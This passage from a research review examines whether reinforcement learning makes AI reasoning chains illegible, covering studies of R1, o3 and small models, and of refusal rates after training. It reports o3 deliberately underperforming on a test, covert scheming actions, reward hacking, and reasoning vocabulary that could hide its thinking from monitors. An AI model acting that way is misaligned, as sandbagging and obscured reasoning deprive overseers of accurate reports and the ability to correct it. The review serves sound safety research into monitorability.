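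A KL penalty may not prevent this. When DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero method to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, it used a penalty strength of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. This kind of penalty limits how fast the prose can change, but it doesn't pull the model back towards its original writing style.

Outcome reward can also change a model's wording without making it harder to read. In R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 steps. Such words help readers see where the model changed course.

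### Arun Jose's study of 14 models

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 models from several developers, using the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1.

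Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the reasoning for illegibility. A score of 1 meant the text was fully readable, 3 meant it was somewhat condensed, and anything above 5 meant it was hard to monitor. Jose split long chains of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had each chunk graded separately. In one passage that scored 8, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" while working on a chemistry problem.

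Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did, and because R1 and R1-Zero were trained from V3, Jose concluded that reinforcement learning had probably caused the change. Qwen3 was a special case because its developers had twice trained it to imitate clean reasoning, once after a round of reinforcement learning. Illegibility was worse late in a chain of thought and on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length. In the paper's abstract, he reports that larger models trained in the same way were less legible, but in his online summary he describes legibility as mostly uncorrelated with size.

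Jose then tested whether the illegible text helped QwQ. He cut its reasoning at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made it answer immediately from what remained. Wrong answers rose by 36% according to the summary, and accuracy fell by 53% according to the abstract. Both figures could describe the same result, a fall in accuracy from about 40% to 19%. Dividing the reasoning into much smaller chunks of 500 characters gave similar results. But the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and left the model less text to work with. A fairer test would remove equally long stretches from chains of thought that stayed readable.

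In another test, Jose sampled 100 attempts by QwQ at each question and checked whether the less legible attempts succeeded more often. They did on some questions but succeeded less often on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061). A second researcher fed complete chains of thought back to QwQ and found that the less legible ones led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

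If illegible attempts succeed no more often than legible ones, outcome reward does not favour them. The correlation is therefore evidence against contrary pressure as the cause, at least in QwQ. Jose thought it unlikely that the models had discovered a more powerful private code, and leaned towards vestigial reasoning as the explanation. He expected that developers could restore readability with little loss of performance, but warned that training models to produce readable-looking reasoning might also train them to make it appear innocent.

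### The same experiment on another server

Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code and a different host. Both runs used 100 questions with three attempts at each, and both hosts apparently stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision.

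| R1's results | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No attempt on the new host scored above 5. Accuracy improved most on the questions where the original text had been least readable. R1's error rate on those questions fell from 78% on the old host to 48% on the new one. nostalgebraist inferred that the original host had set the model up incorrectly. A faulty setup can make R1 produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text that looks almost like words drawn at random.

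Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He added that the grader had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. He still found the usefulness tests interesting, and thought the Qwen results depended less on the host, though he was not confident of that. He also noted that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it might have written instead.

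*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) likewise describes trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models and problems with using a language model as the judge. R1 is therefore no longer a clear example of reasoning that outcome reward made unreadable. The contrast with DeepSeek-V3 is also weaker evidence, because a fault on R1's host, rather than training, could have produced it. The evidence for R1-Zero is stronger, since DeepSeek itself observed that model's poor readability. It remains unexplained why the final responses in Jose's study were coherent, since a faulty server can garble final responses as well as reasoning.

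### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

The strangest reasoning comes from o3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of how to stop models from pursuing hidden aims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training o3 to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers relied on the chain of thought to interpret the models' behaviour, and they urged developers to keep it transparent.

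They also compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning. The odd vocabulary was more common on GPQA than in the tests for scheming, so it was not limited to situations where concealment might have been useful. 1a3orn had suspected that the published examples were perhaps one in a thousand, but withdrew that estimate after seeing the figures.

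A patient reader can work out what some of o3's odd words mean. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen, the lead author of the anti-scheming study, and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved during its capability training, the reinforcement learning meant to make it better at tasks, before any safety training. As training went on, the model used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be checking or scoring it from outside the scenario. It used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

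Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these shifts in meaning only after extensive reading by hand, because the sentences look normal. A person who took "watchers" to mean characters in the scenario would miss that o3's reasoning was about its graders. Such shifts can therefore be harder for a monitor to notice than gibberish.

o3's reasoning was hard to follow even where the words made sense. In the discussion of the post *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, Schoen wrote that o3's text was often compatible with many mutually exclusive explanations of its actions. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. It reasoned at length about how an examiner could tell a cunning model from an incompetent one, then deliberately scored low to show that it was cunning. The passage is roughly intelligible, but phrases such as "overshadow parted illusions"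 interrupt it at the decisive moment.

Other strings seem to have no function. nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about a phrase made of the model's favourite words until it worked out what the phrase meant. o3 tried counting letters and shifting them through the alphabet, then wrote one 14-word sequence 14 times in a row before moving on. If the repetition helped, it was a very inefficient method.

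### Repeated nonsense after safety training

Schoen originally thought that capability training had produced all of this. OpenAI then released a few chains of thought that o3 produced after capability training but before safety training. Words such as "Redwood" and an oddly placed "Myself" were already common, but runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the finished model. Schoen concluded that the extreme repetition came mostly from safety training, and called this surprising.

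OpenAI's safety training for o3 included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought that reason about safety rules. So the nonsense in o3's reasoning, the most notorious in any released model, increased at a stage when OpenAI was training the reasoning directly. This is a problem for the argument in premises, which attributes the loss of readable reasoning to a reward that ignores the reasoning. Imitation is supposed to keep language close to human text, and Sullivan and Koller's second theorem gives an upper bound on drift under fine-tuning. However, the theorem allows drift to increase below that bound, and it does not cover fine-tuning that follows a long run of reinforcement learning.

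Nobody outside OpenAI can say what in the safety training had this effect. The fine-tuning examples may have contained odd text, or fitting new habits onto an already unusual style may have made the model less stable. The published sample is also small, but the comparison supports the conclusion that words changed their meaning during capability training and that most of the pointless repetition came later.

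### Later OpenAI models

The odd vocabulary persisted in models released after o3. Excerpts published by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, show "marinade" and "illusions" in the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Two GPT-5.2 chains of thought in a research paper contain none of these words, but two examples are too few to establish a trend.

OpenAI published a system card, or safety document, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It reports that Apollo found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%). The rate for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into loops. By this measure, the newer model's reasoning was less readable than that of its predecessors, although more than 99% of its tokens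 were still in Latin script.

These models may not be independent evidence. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series partly on reasoning written by o3. If so, the later models could have learned o3's vocabulary by imitating it, and one unusual training run would explain the vocabulary of the whole family. Developers can filter such text before reusing it, but outsiders do not know how thoroughly OpenAI did.

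### Is drift the default?

The people who have examined this evidence most closely disagree about what to expect from a model whose developer does nothing to keep its reasoning readable.

1a3orn thinks that much of what looks like a new language is human shorthand. The evidence comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. On logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model increasingly dropped verbs and spaces as it reasoned, and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". An efficient code invented by the model should use fewer tokens than ordinary words, but "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

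The stray Chinese text fits the same explanation. In one example, the model wrote a meaningless phrase that differs from the Chinese for "also don't know" by a single character with the same pronunciation. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, so the model presumably learned it from their hasty notes. On this account, the model imitates people as much as before, but its text is harder to read because the writing it imitates is less careful. This evidence does not extend to o3, whose repeated phrases do not resemble anyone's notes. 1a3orn attributes those phrases to a poor training setup that OpenAI will have every reason to fix.

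nostalgebraist regards o3 as the outlier. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families reads much more like ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. In nostalgebraist's view, the demands of performance barely constrain readability at present. It can go either way, depending on the model's starting point and on details of the training. If o3's style were what happens when developers take no trouble over readability, some other company should have arrived at it by accident.

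Schoen argues that words will change their meaning under outcome reward unless something counters it. This is a narrower claim than critics sometimes attribute to the drift view, since it does not require a wholly new language or endless repetition. Schoen compares the result to private notes typed on a phone, which evolve until nobody else can read them. The evidence includes o3's "watchers", R1-Zero's poor readability, and a paper from Meta in which reinforcement learning on programming tasks sometimes reinforced gibberish that happened to accompany success. Schoen thinks developers could probably prevent the drift with little effort, but doubts they will be disciplined about it.

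1a3orn accepts that a model might give a word like "watchers" a special meaning, but considers this ordinary jargon, well short of a new language. Schoen replies that jargon is enough to defeat a monitor. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much change counts as a loss of readability. The remaining factual dispute is whether other models would show similar shifts of meaning if someone examined them as closely as Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3. Judging that R1's reasoning flows well does not test for such shifts. Controlled training runs can address the question more directly. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that in its runs, strange text usually accompanied a little legible reasoning that solved the problem.

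### Readable models whose reasoning reached a grader

Claude models, once the best evidence that long reinforcement learning could leave reasoning readable without special measures, are now weaker evidence because their training involved the reasoning more directly than was thought. According to nostalgebraist's summary of Anthropic's statements, the company directly supervised the chain of thought with reinforcement learning in models before Claude 4.5. It stopped with Claude 4.5, but models from then on first learned to imitate reasoning from their predecessors. Anthropic then found that it had accidentally sent the chain of thought to the grader in some training episodes of several recent models. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* estimates that such leaks affected 8% or more of training.

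The grader had no instructions on how to treat the reasoning, but it could still have scored responses higher when their reasoning was clear and well-mannered. Schoen has argued for some time that Anthropic's training put significant pressure on the chain of thought. He quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who at first disagreed but now guesses that every Claude model has had significant training on its chain of thought. If so, Claude's readable English is a result of such training and is little evidence of what happens without it. Jose had raised another possibility, that Claude models had less outcome training on extended reasoning, based on the fact that they gained less than other models from reasoning at length.

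nostalgebraist questions whether the leaks explain much. OpenAI deliberately trained o3's reasoning and made it less readable, so it is not obvious that an accidental exposure at Anthropic made Claude's more readable. Schoen answers that the two kinds of training differ: o3 imitated examples, whereas a grader that prefers helpful and harmless text rewards reasoning for looking that way. That distinction is sound, but neither developer has published a comparison with and without the exposure, so the size of its effect is unknown.

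### What outsiders can infer

When a developer does not disclose what pressure it put on the reasoning, a readable chain of thought has two possible explanations. Outcome reward may not have changed the prose, or it may have changed it and another part of training changed it back. nostalgebraist complained that Schoen could count every unreadable model as support and attribute every readable one to hidden countermeasures. Schoen likewise complained that critics explained each unreadable model by a different fault in its setup. Both complaints are fair, because without the training details almost any new model can be explained under either view.

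Many heavily trained models reason in ordinary English, so outcome reward as developers use it does not inevitably destroy readability. But R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read when DeepSeek left it unscored, so readability does not always survive on its own. Counting how many models stay readable adds little, because models that learn from each other's reasoning share habits.

Saved versions from a single training run are more informative because they share a starting model and recipe. The versions of o3 that OpenAI examined allow a rare comparison between readability and conduct. In one test, the model had to give a safety board an honest copy of answers it had submitted privately. Its rate of misconduct fluctuated during capability training but showed no significant net change, even as words like "watchers" took on new meanings. In many other tests, misconduct stayed high or increased,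 while successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare.

After safety training, o3 repeated nonsense far more often in general, but its misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a scenario where an honest log would bring a penalty. On the test with a threshold for deployment, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A developer who had treated the repeated nonsense as a warning sign would have been right about the deployment test but badly wrong about the log test. The improvement on the log test is uncertain because o3 also mentioned graders and oversight less often there, in 2.7% of attempts, down from 54.9%. OpenAI has not yet established whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has only stopped writing those thoughts down.

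## Training experiments on readable reasoning

Researchers who run their own training experiments choose the starting model and the reward, so they can change one thing and see how the language changes. The earliest such experiments predate reasoning models and used pairs of small networks that had to send each other messages.

### Two translators and their English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, linked two translation models. The first turned a French sentence into English, and the second turned that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples. Lee and colleagues then trained the pair on image captions, giving the first model a higher reward when its English message made the correct German sentence more probable. The reward did not depend on whether the message was good English.

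They scored the output with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a text matches a human translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The first model repeated words and often left out grammatical ones such as "to". One trained pair used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translator had written "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so this meaning must have arisen between the two models.

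Lee and colleagues then added a term to the reward for how probable a separate language model found the English. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered to 21.63 and the grammar mostly returned, but the translations still lost some of the meaning. For an old man in a black jacket, the French-to-English model wrote "a old man in a jacket". The added term measured only how likely the sentence was as English, not whether it matched the French. A further term for how well the sentence matched the picture raised the English score to 23.65. The German score also improved with each addition, to 26.88 and then 27.87, so in this game more natural English did not reduce performance on the task.

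The English seems to have changed through both contrary pressure and undirected drift. Some of the changes were useful, since the German score reached only 22.37 when Lee and colleagues froze the first model and trained only the second. Dropping words that gave the second model little information is an example of contrary pressure. Replacing "child" with "punk" looks like undirected drift, because "punk" is no better a word for a child.

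A year later, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found the same decline with a different training method. The German score rose 11.3 points and the English score fell 10.2. To counter this, they alternated task training with imitation. They copied the model, trained the copy briefly on the task, and then had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. With this method, the German score rose 12.6 points and the English score held steady, even though the model was imitating another model's text rather than a person's. Lu and colleagues suggest that brief imitation passes on the regular parts of a language more easily than the quirks.

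Imitation training protected the English only while it continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped alternating between imitation and task training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with task training alone, the English score dropped sharply each time while the German score kept rising. If reasoning models behave the same way, imitation training before a long run of outcome reward will not keep the prose readable throughout the run.

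The analogy is limited because a chain of thought has no separate reader like the second model, which received information only through the English message and kept learning to read whatever the first model sent. A model can also often reach its answer partly without its chain of thought.

### RLVR and imitation on the same problems

Sullivan and Koller tested reasoning models more directly, and also proved that outcome reward puts no limit on drift. They trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of each model learned by RLVR, and the other by SFT on the dataset's worked solutions. They trained each version with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

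Sullivan and Koller measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning, because nobody can compute a model's distance from human language as a whole. They cut each chain of thought at ten evenly spaced points, from 0% to 90% of the text. Three small chat models read each fragment without the question and guessed the final answer of the model that wrote it. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even when the answer itself was wrong. The scores below are the areas between the accuracy curves for RLVR and SFT, and a negative score means that the RLVR text was harder for the chat models to follow.

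| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Readability, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Readability to sibling runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Readability to sibling runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between Qwen and the other two models to what each could do before RLVR. Before RLVR, a base model doesn't stop after answering but goes on to invent and answer new questions, and the grader scores only the last answer it finds. Qwen's last answer was right on 20% of problems, and on another 41% its first answer was right but its last was wrong. About two thirds of its improvement under RLVR could therefore come from learning to stop. For Llama and Gemma,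 the same two percentages add up to only 8% and 3%, so they had to learn to solve the problems. On this account, a model's language drifts only when it has to learn an ability it didn't already have.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because it compares two models with one. Besides differing from the others in how new the task was to it, Qwen is much better at the problems, and readers can follow correct arithmetic more easily than muddled arithmetic, whatever the style. A stronger test would train the same model on some tasks it can nearly do and on others it cannot. Gemma also complicates the hypothesis, because it knew the least at the start yet drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change its weights much. If so, drift should be greatest on tasks that are new to the model but still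 within its reach.

They also reported no readability scores for the base models before training, so the gap between RLVR and SFT could mean that RLVR made the text harder to follow, that imitating tidy solutions made it easier, or both. The sample texts from the RLVR versions are in plain English, though wordy. In one, about a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount, the Llama model writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100" before correctly answering $70. This is a very small example of words not matching what they refer to, and Sullivan and Koller accept that nothing in these runs approaches the illegibility seen in some frontier models.

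Sullivan and Koller gave each run's reasoning to the four sibling runs that had the same starting model and training method but a different seed. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR siblings understood each other's reasoning less well than SFT siblings did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. This would favour undirected drift, because training should push every run towards a shorthand that made the sums easier.

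However, outside readers also had trouble with the same texts, and the gap was larger for them than for siblings in all four comparisons. This is what we would expect if RLVR text were harder for anyone to follow. SFT siblings also have a reason to understand each other, since they all imitated the same solutions. To show that the runs had developed separate ways of writing, we would need to find that each run reads its own text better than its siblings do.

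### Attempts to produce gibberish on purpose

A 2025 project in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, tried to make models write unreadable reasoning that still worked, so that others could study it. The team started with models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained these models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt at a question relative to other attempts at it. The problems came from GSM8K and from Big-Math, a larger collection that includes competition problems. Another language model graded the reasoning's readability from 0 to 100.

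Adding randomness worked best. A language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At temperature 1 the model's own probabilities apply, and at higher temperatures unlikely words turn up more often. The SPAR team raised the temperature to 1.5 and added an entropy bonus, a small reward for being less predictable. In several runs on GSM8K, the smaller model then wrote more and more stray words while its accuracy held steady or rose. This happened little or not at all without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3.

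The strange words had no visible function, since the ordinary reasoning around them was enough to solve the problem. The model seemed to have learned to ignore them. When the team asked a model what its strange words meant, it could not explain them or even repeat them correctly.

The entropy bonus directly rewards unusual text, so those runs partly show contrary pressure that the researchers added. A longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems used no bonus. The model still picked up some nonsense while training at temperature 1.5, and kept writing it when later sampled at temperature 1. This is good evidence for undirected drift. Sampling at high temperature put odd words into many attempts, training reinforced each successful attempt as a whole, and some of the odd words became habits.

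Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" turned up in several high-temperature runs with different seeds, which is the opposite of what Sullivan and Koller concluded about their own runs. The high-temperature runs all started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, and perhaps it already tended to produce these words, or they disturbed its reasoning least. Drift that begins by chance can still tend towards the same few words.

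Sullivan and Koller sampled at temperatures of only 0.3 or 0.5 and still found a difference in readability, but the two projects tested for different things. A judge checking for foreign words and bad grammar would count the sentence about the $100 dog as readable.

The team also reversed the KL penalty, so that the model earned reward for moving away from its reference model. This reward pushes directly against ordinary language, yet it did surprisingly little harm to readability. Models often solved the problem in normal prose and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Such padding is an easy way to differ from the reference model because it leaves the reasoning unchanged. At a temperature of 0.3, models given this reward often stayed fully readable through two passes over the data.

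Length limits seemed more likely to produce a private shorthand, since they reward compression. The SPAR team penalized every token above or below a target. With a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets, the 7-billion-parameter model shortened its reasoning to about 270 tokens on the short-target problems and was 86.5% accurate on them, against 88.8% on the others. When the team set a 50-token target for every problem and trained on some 30,000 problems, the model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens but mostly stopped using them for useful reasoning. A more gradual schedule reduced the length to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, and the reasoning was still generally legible. None of these runs produced an effective compressed language.

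Another researcher, commenting on the results, had seen gibberish arise from the opposite pressure, to write more. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was writing less and less as it trained on forecasting questions, so the researcher penalised it for straying from about 1,000 tokens. Its prose turned strange, and with a target of around 1,600 tokens it became complete nonsense. The researcher had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it makes sense that a model rewarded for reaching a certain length would add filler.

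### Whether the reasoning still matters to the answer

These experiments measure how well a reader can follow the text, but not whether the model relied on it to reach the answer. Sullivan and Koller tested that reliance by giving each model a chain of thought it had written for a different problem. The probability of its original answer dropped steeply, by about 0.6 or more in the Llama runs trained with RLVR. The reasoning in those runs had become harder to follow than in the SFT runs, but the models still relied on it.

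Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found many cases of the reverse, where a model wrote reasoning that hardly affected its answer. To measure *causal importance*, they cut the reasoning short at every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the early cuts make no difference, the model had settled on its answer before it began to write. To measure *sufficiency*, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. If both attempts agree, the reasoning is enough to work out the answer without the question. Readable reasoning can fail both tests, for example if it consists of fluent generalities.

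Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On a task that involved rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. But both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

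To find out why, they trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, this version scored about five points higher on average. On the others, the version that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So the reasoning seems to have lost its content mainly where the model didn't need it. Most of this looks like undirected change in text that the reward did nothing to preserve, although the five-point gap may also reflect some pressure against reasoning.

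To repair this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and, before RLVR, trained the model to imitate explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With no examples, sufficiency fell below 0.1 during RLVR. With only two or eight examples it ended at around 0.5, and with 512 at about 0.75, and the model's final accuracy was also higher. These gains continued to grow during RLVR, whereas the effect of a little prior imitation did not last in the translation game. However, the runs were short, and in these tasks clear reasoning helped the model find the answer.

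In a separate experiment, they left out the examples and added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Both measures rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. Sullivan and Koller expect the trade-off on the hardest tasks, and these tasks are far easier.

### When outcome reward makes reasoning more revealing

Some researchers had noticed that models become easier to monitor early in RLVR, although nothing rewards this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined the effect in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. In most tests, they added a hint about the answer to the question, and a second model read the chain of thought and judged whether the hint had swayed the answer. The monitorability score is the share of swayed answers that the second model identifies multiplied by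 the share of unswayed answers that it correctly clears, so judging by coin toss would score 0.25. The score measures whether the reasoning discloses an influence, and is a poor measure of the quality of the prose.

Scores rose, mostly in the first 300 of 800 training steps. The largest early gain, 0.17, came from training on instruction following, where the model must satisfy explicit constraints such as a required format. Training on mathematics gave an early gain of 0.11 followed by a loss of 0.04, and training on science gave a gain of 0.06. These early figures slightly overstate the improvement, because they compare the best version from the first 300 steps with the starting model, and the best of several noisy scores will usually look like an improvement. Better disclosure did not follow from greater ability, and the two were sometimes negatively correlated across versions of the models.

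The gain from instruction following is the clearest spillover in these experiments, and it is helpful. The reward depended only on the response and its format, yet the reasoning became more informative. Xiong and colleagues link the gains to the model becoming more certain about what it writes and attending more to the prompt. But the monitor scored better where the model attended less to its reasoning while writing the answer. A model could therefore mention the hint faithfully because it attends closely to the prompt, while its reasoning has little effect on the answer. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues warn of a false sense of monitorability. They also changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the hint tests in Qwen3-4B, but less consistently in the smaller model.

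They then trained the smaller model for 400 steps each on easy, mixed and hard mathematics problems. Its average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with the mixture and 0.21 with hard ones, which is no better than chance. This is closer to testing one model on familiar and unfamiliar work than Sullivan and Koller's comparison was, but it doesn't show that hard problems cause drift. Xiong and colleagues think the model solved too few of the hard problems for training to strengthen its habits, so it may only have missed the improvement that came from training on easier ones.

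### From small models to large ones

None of these models has more than 7 billion weights, and most of the runs were short. Positive results should carry over to larger models better than negative ones. If a small model can pick up useless words because they happened to accompany success, a large one could too, since training rewards whole attempts in both. How often this happens will depend on the temperature, the data and the length of training, and we can infer very little about a frontier run from the SPAR threshold of 1.5.

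The failure to find a working shorthand is the result least likely to generalize to larger models or longer training. A model with 7 billion weights may be unable to invent a code that a much larger one could, a caveat the SPAR team raise about their own experiments with length limits. They also think that a model might start to use its nonsense words if it trained for longer. One commenter expects this to happen by default, because a model needs nothing extra to use words it already produces. If so, short runs would show only drift, and the contrary pressure would appear later.

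Model size could also change how much the written reasoning matters. A larger model can do more of a given problem without writing anything down, and Yu and colleagues' evidence suggests that this is when the written reasoning loses its content. But developers also give larger models longer problems, which the models can't solve without writing down intermediate steps. The small experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

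DeepSeek saw language mixing in both a large model, R1-Zero, and a 7-billion-weight model, though the smaller model's training run was much longer than those of Xiong and colleagues. The new meanings that o3 gave to words such as "watchers" have no clear counterpart in the small models. The closest case in these experiments is the Llama model's $100 dog, which may be only a small model's mistake.

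## Training experiments where the reward ignores moral conduct

When a model trains on mathematics problems, the reward usually does not depend on how the model responds to a request for help with a crime, or on whether it admits ignorance. Such conduct is much like an unscored chain of thought in this respect, so it offers a fair test of the argument in the premises. Most researchers who have run this test measured how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after training. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict disappears once we separate reinforcement learning from imitation.

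### Refusals after reinforcement learning

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can improve a model's reasoning without weakening its refusals. They support this with a theorem and tests on released and newly trained models.

The theorem starts from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, which weights each kind of response by w = exp(reward / b). If s is the chance that a given kind of response is safe, average safety changes by

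change in safety = Cov(s, w) / (average of w)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far s and w rise and fall together across the reference model's responses. If safe and unsafe responses earn the same reward on average, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was. This extends the earlier result for a single yes/no habit.

Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward meets this condition, for example by giving zero reward outside the target task. But they derive the ideal policy separately for each prompt. A request for help with a burglary never comes up in mathematics training, so the ideal policy answers it exactly as the reference model would. The theorem therefore doesn't account for spillover through shared weights, which is the most likely way for mathematics training to affect refusals.

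They also prove an upper limit on the change for cases where the condition fails. The limit is loose at the penalty strengths they used, 0.001 and 0.0001, because the ideal policy then gives almost only correct answers. It allows safety to change by up to 50 percentage points if the reference model was right 80% of the time, and by any amount if the reference model was right half the time or less.

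Cho and colleagues tested six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT, all from the Qwen2.5 family, on 1,418 harmful prompts. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The table gives the rates for BeaverTails, the largest of the five prompt sets, and the change over all five. That change was calculated from the published rates for each set.

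| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | Change, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained only | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics, other algorithm | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| 7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| 7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
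| 32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
| 32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| 32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average fall in harmfulness after RLVR comes entirely from Math-7B, which already gave harmful responses to most BeaverTails prompts before training and so had little good conduct to lose. The other four models all became slightly more harmful. The most relevant here are the three that started from an "Instruct" model, which had already been trained to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Their harmful-response rates rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. For the 32-billion-weight model, the rise on BeaverTails is too large to be sampling noise, but it is far smaller than the rise after SFT from the same starting point.

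However, the RLVR run also improved that model's mathematics much less than SFT did. The model's score on a standard set of 500 problems went from 81.6% to 82.2%, and it solved one more of the 30 problems in a hard competition. The two SFT models scored above 91% on the first test and solved 16 and 18 of the competition problems. A run that changes little else will probably have little effect on refusals too. Results from the pretrained 7B model partly answer this objection, because it gained nearly 14 points on the same 500 problems while its harm rate rose by only 2.6.

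### Refusals after imitating worked solutions

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) report much larger losses. They tested nine openly released reasoning models on 313 harmful prompts. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. The prompts contained no attempts to trick the models, and the extra training had covered only mathematics, science, puzzles or code.

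Five of the nine models learned by SFT alone, including two distilled from R1, which means they were trained to imitate its outputs. A sixth combined SFT with reinforcement learning, and how the seventh was trained is unknown. Yong and Bach list the other two as trained by reinforcement learning, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a model distilled from R1. That leaves only UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do this.

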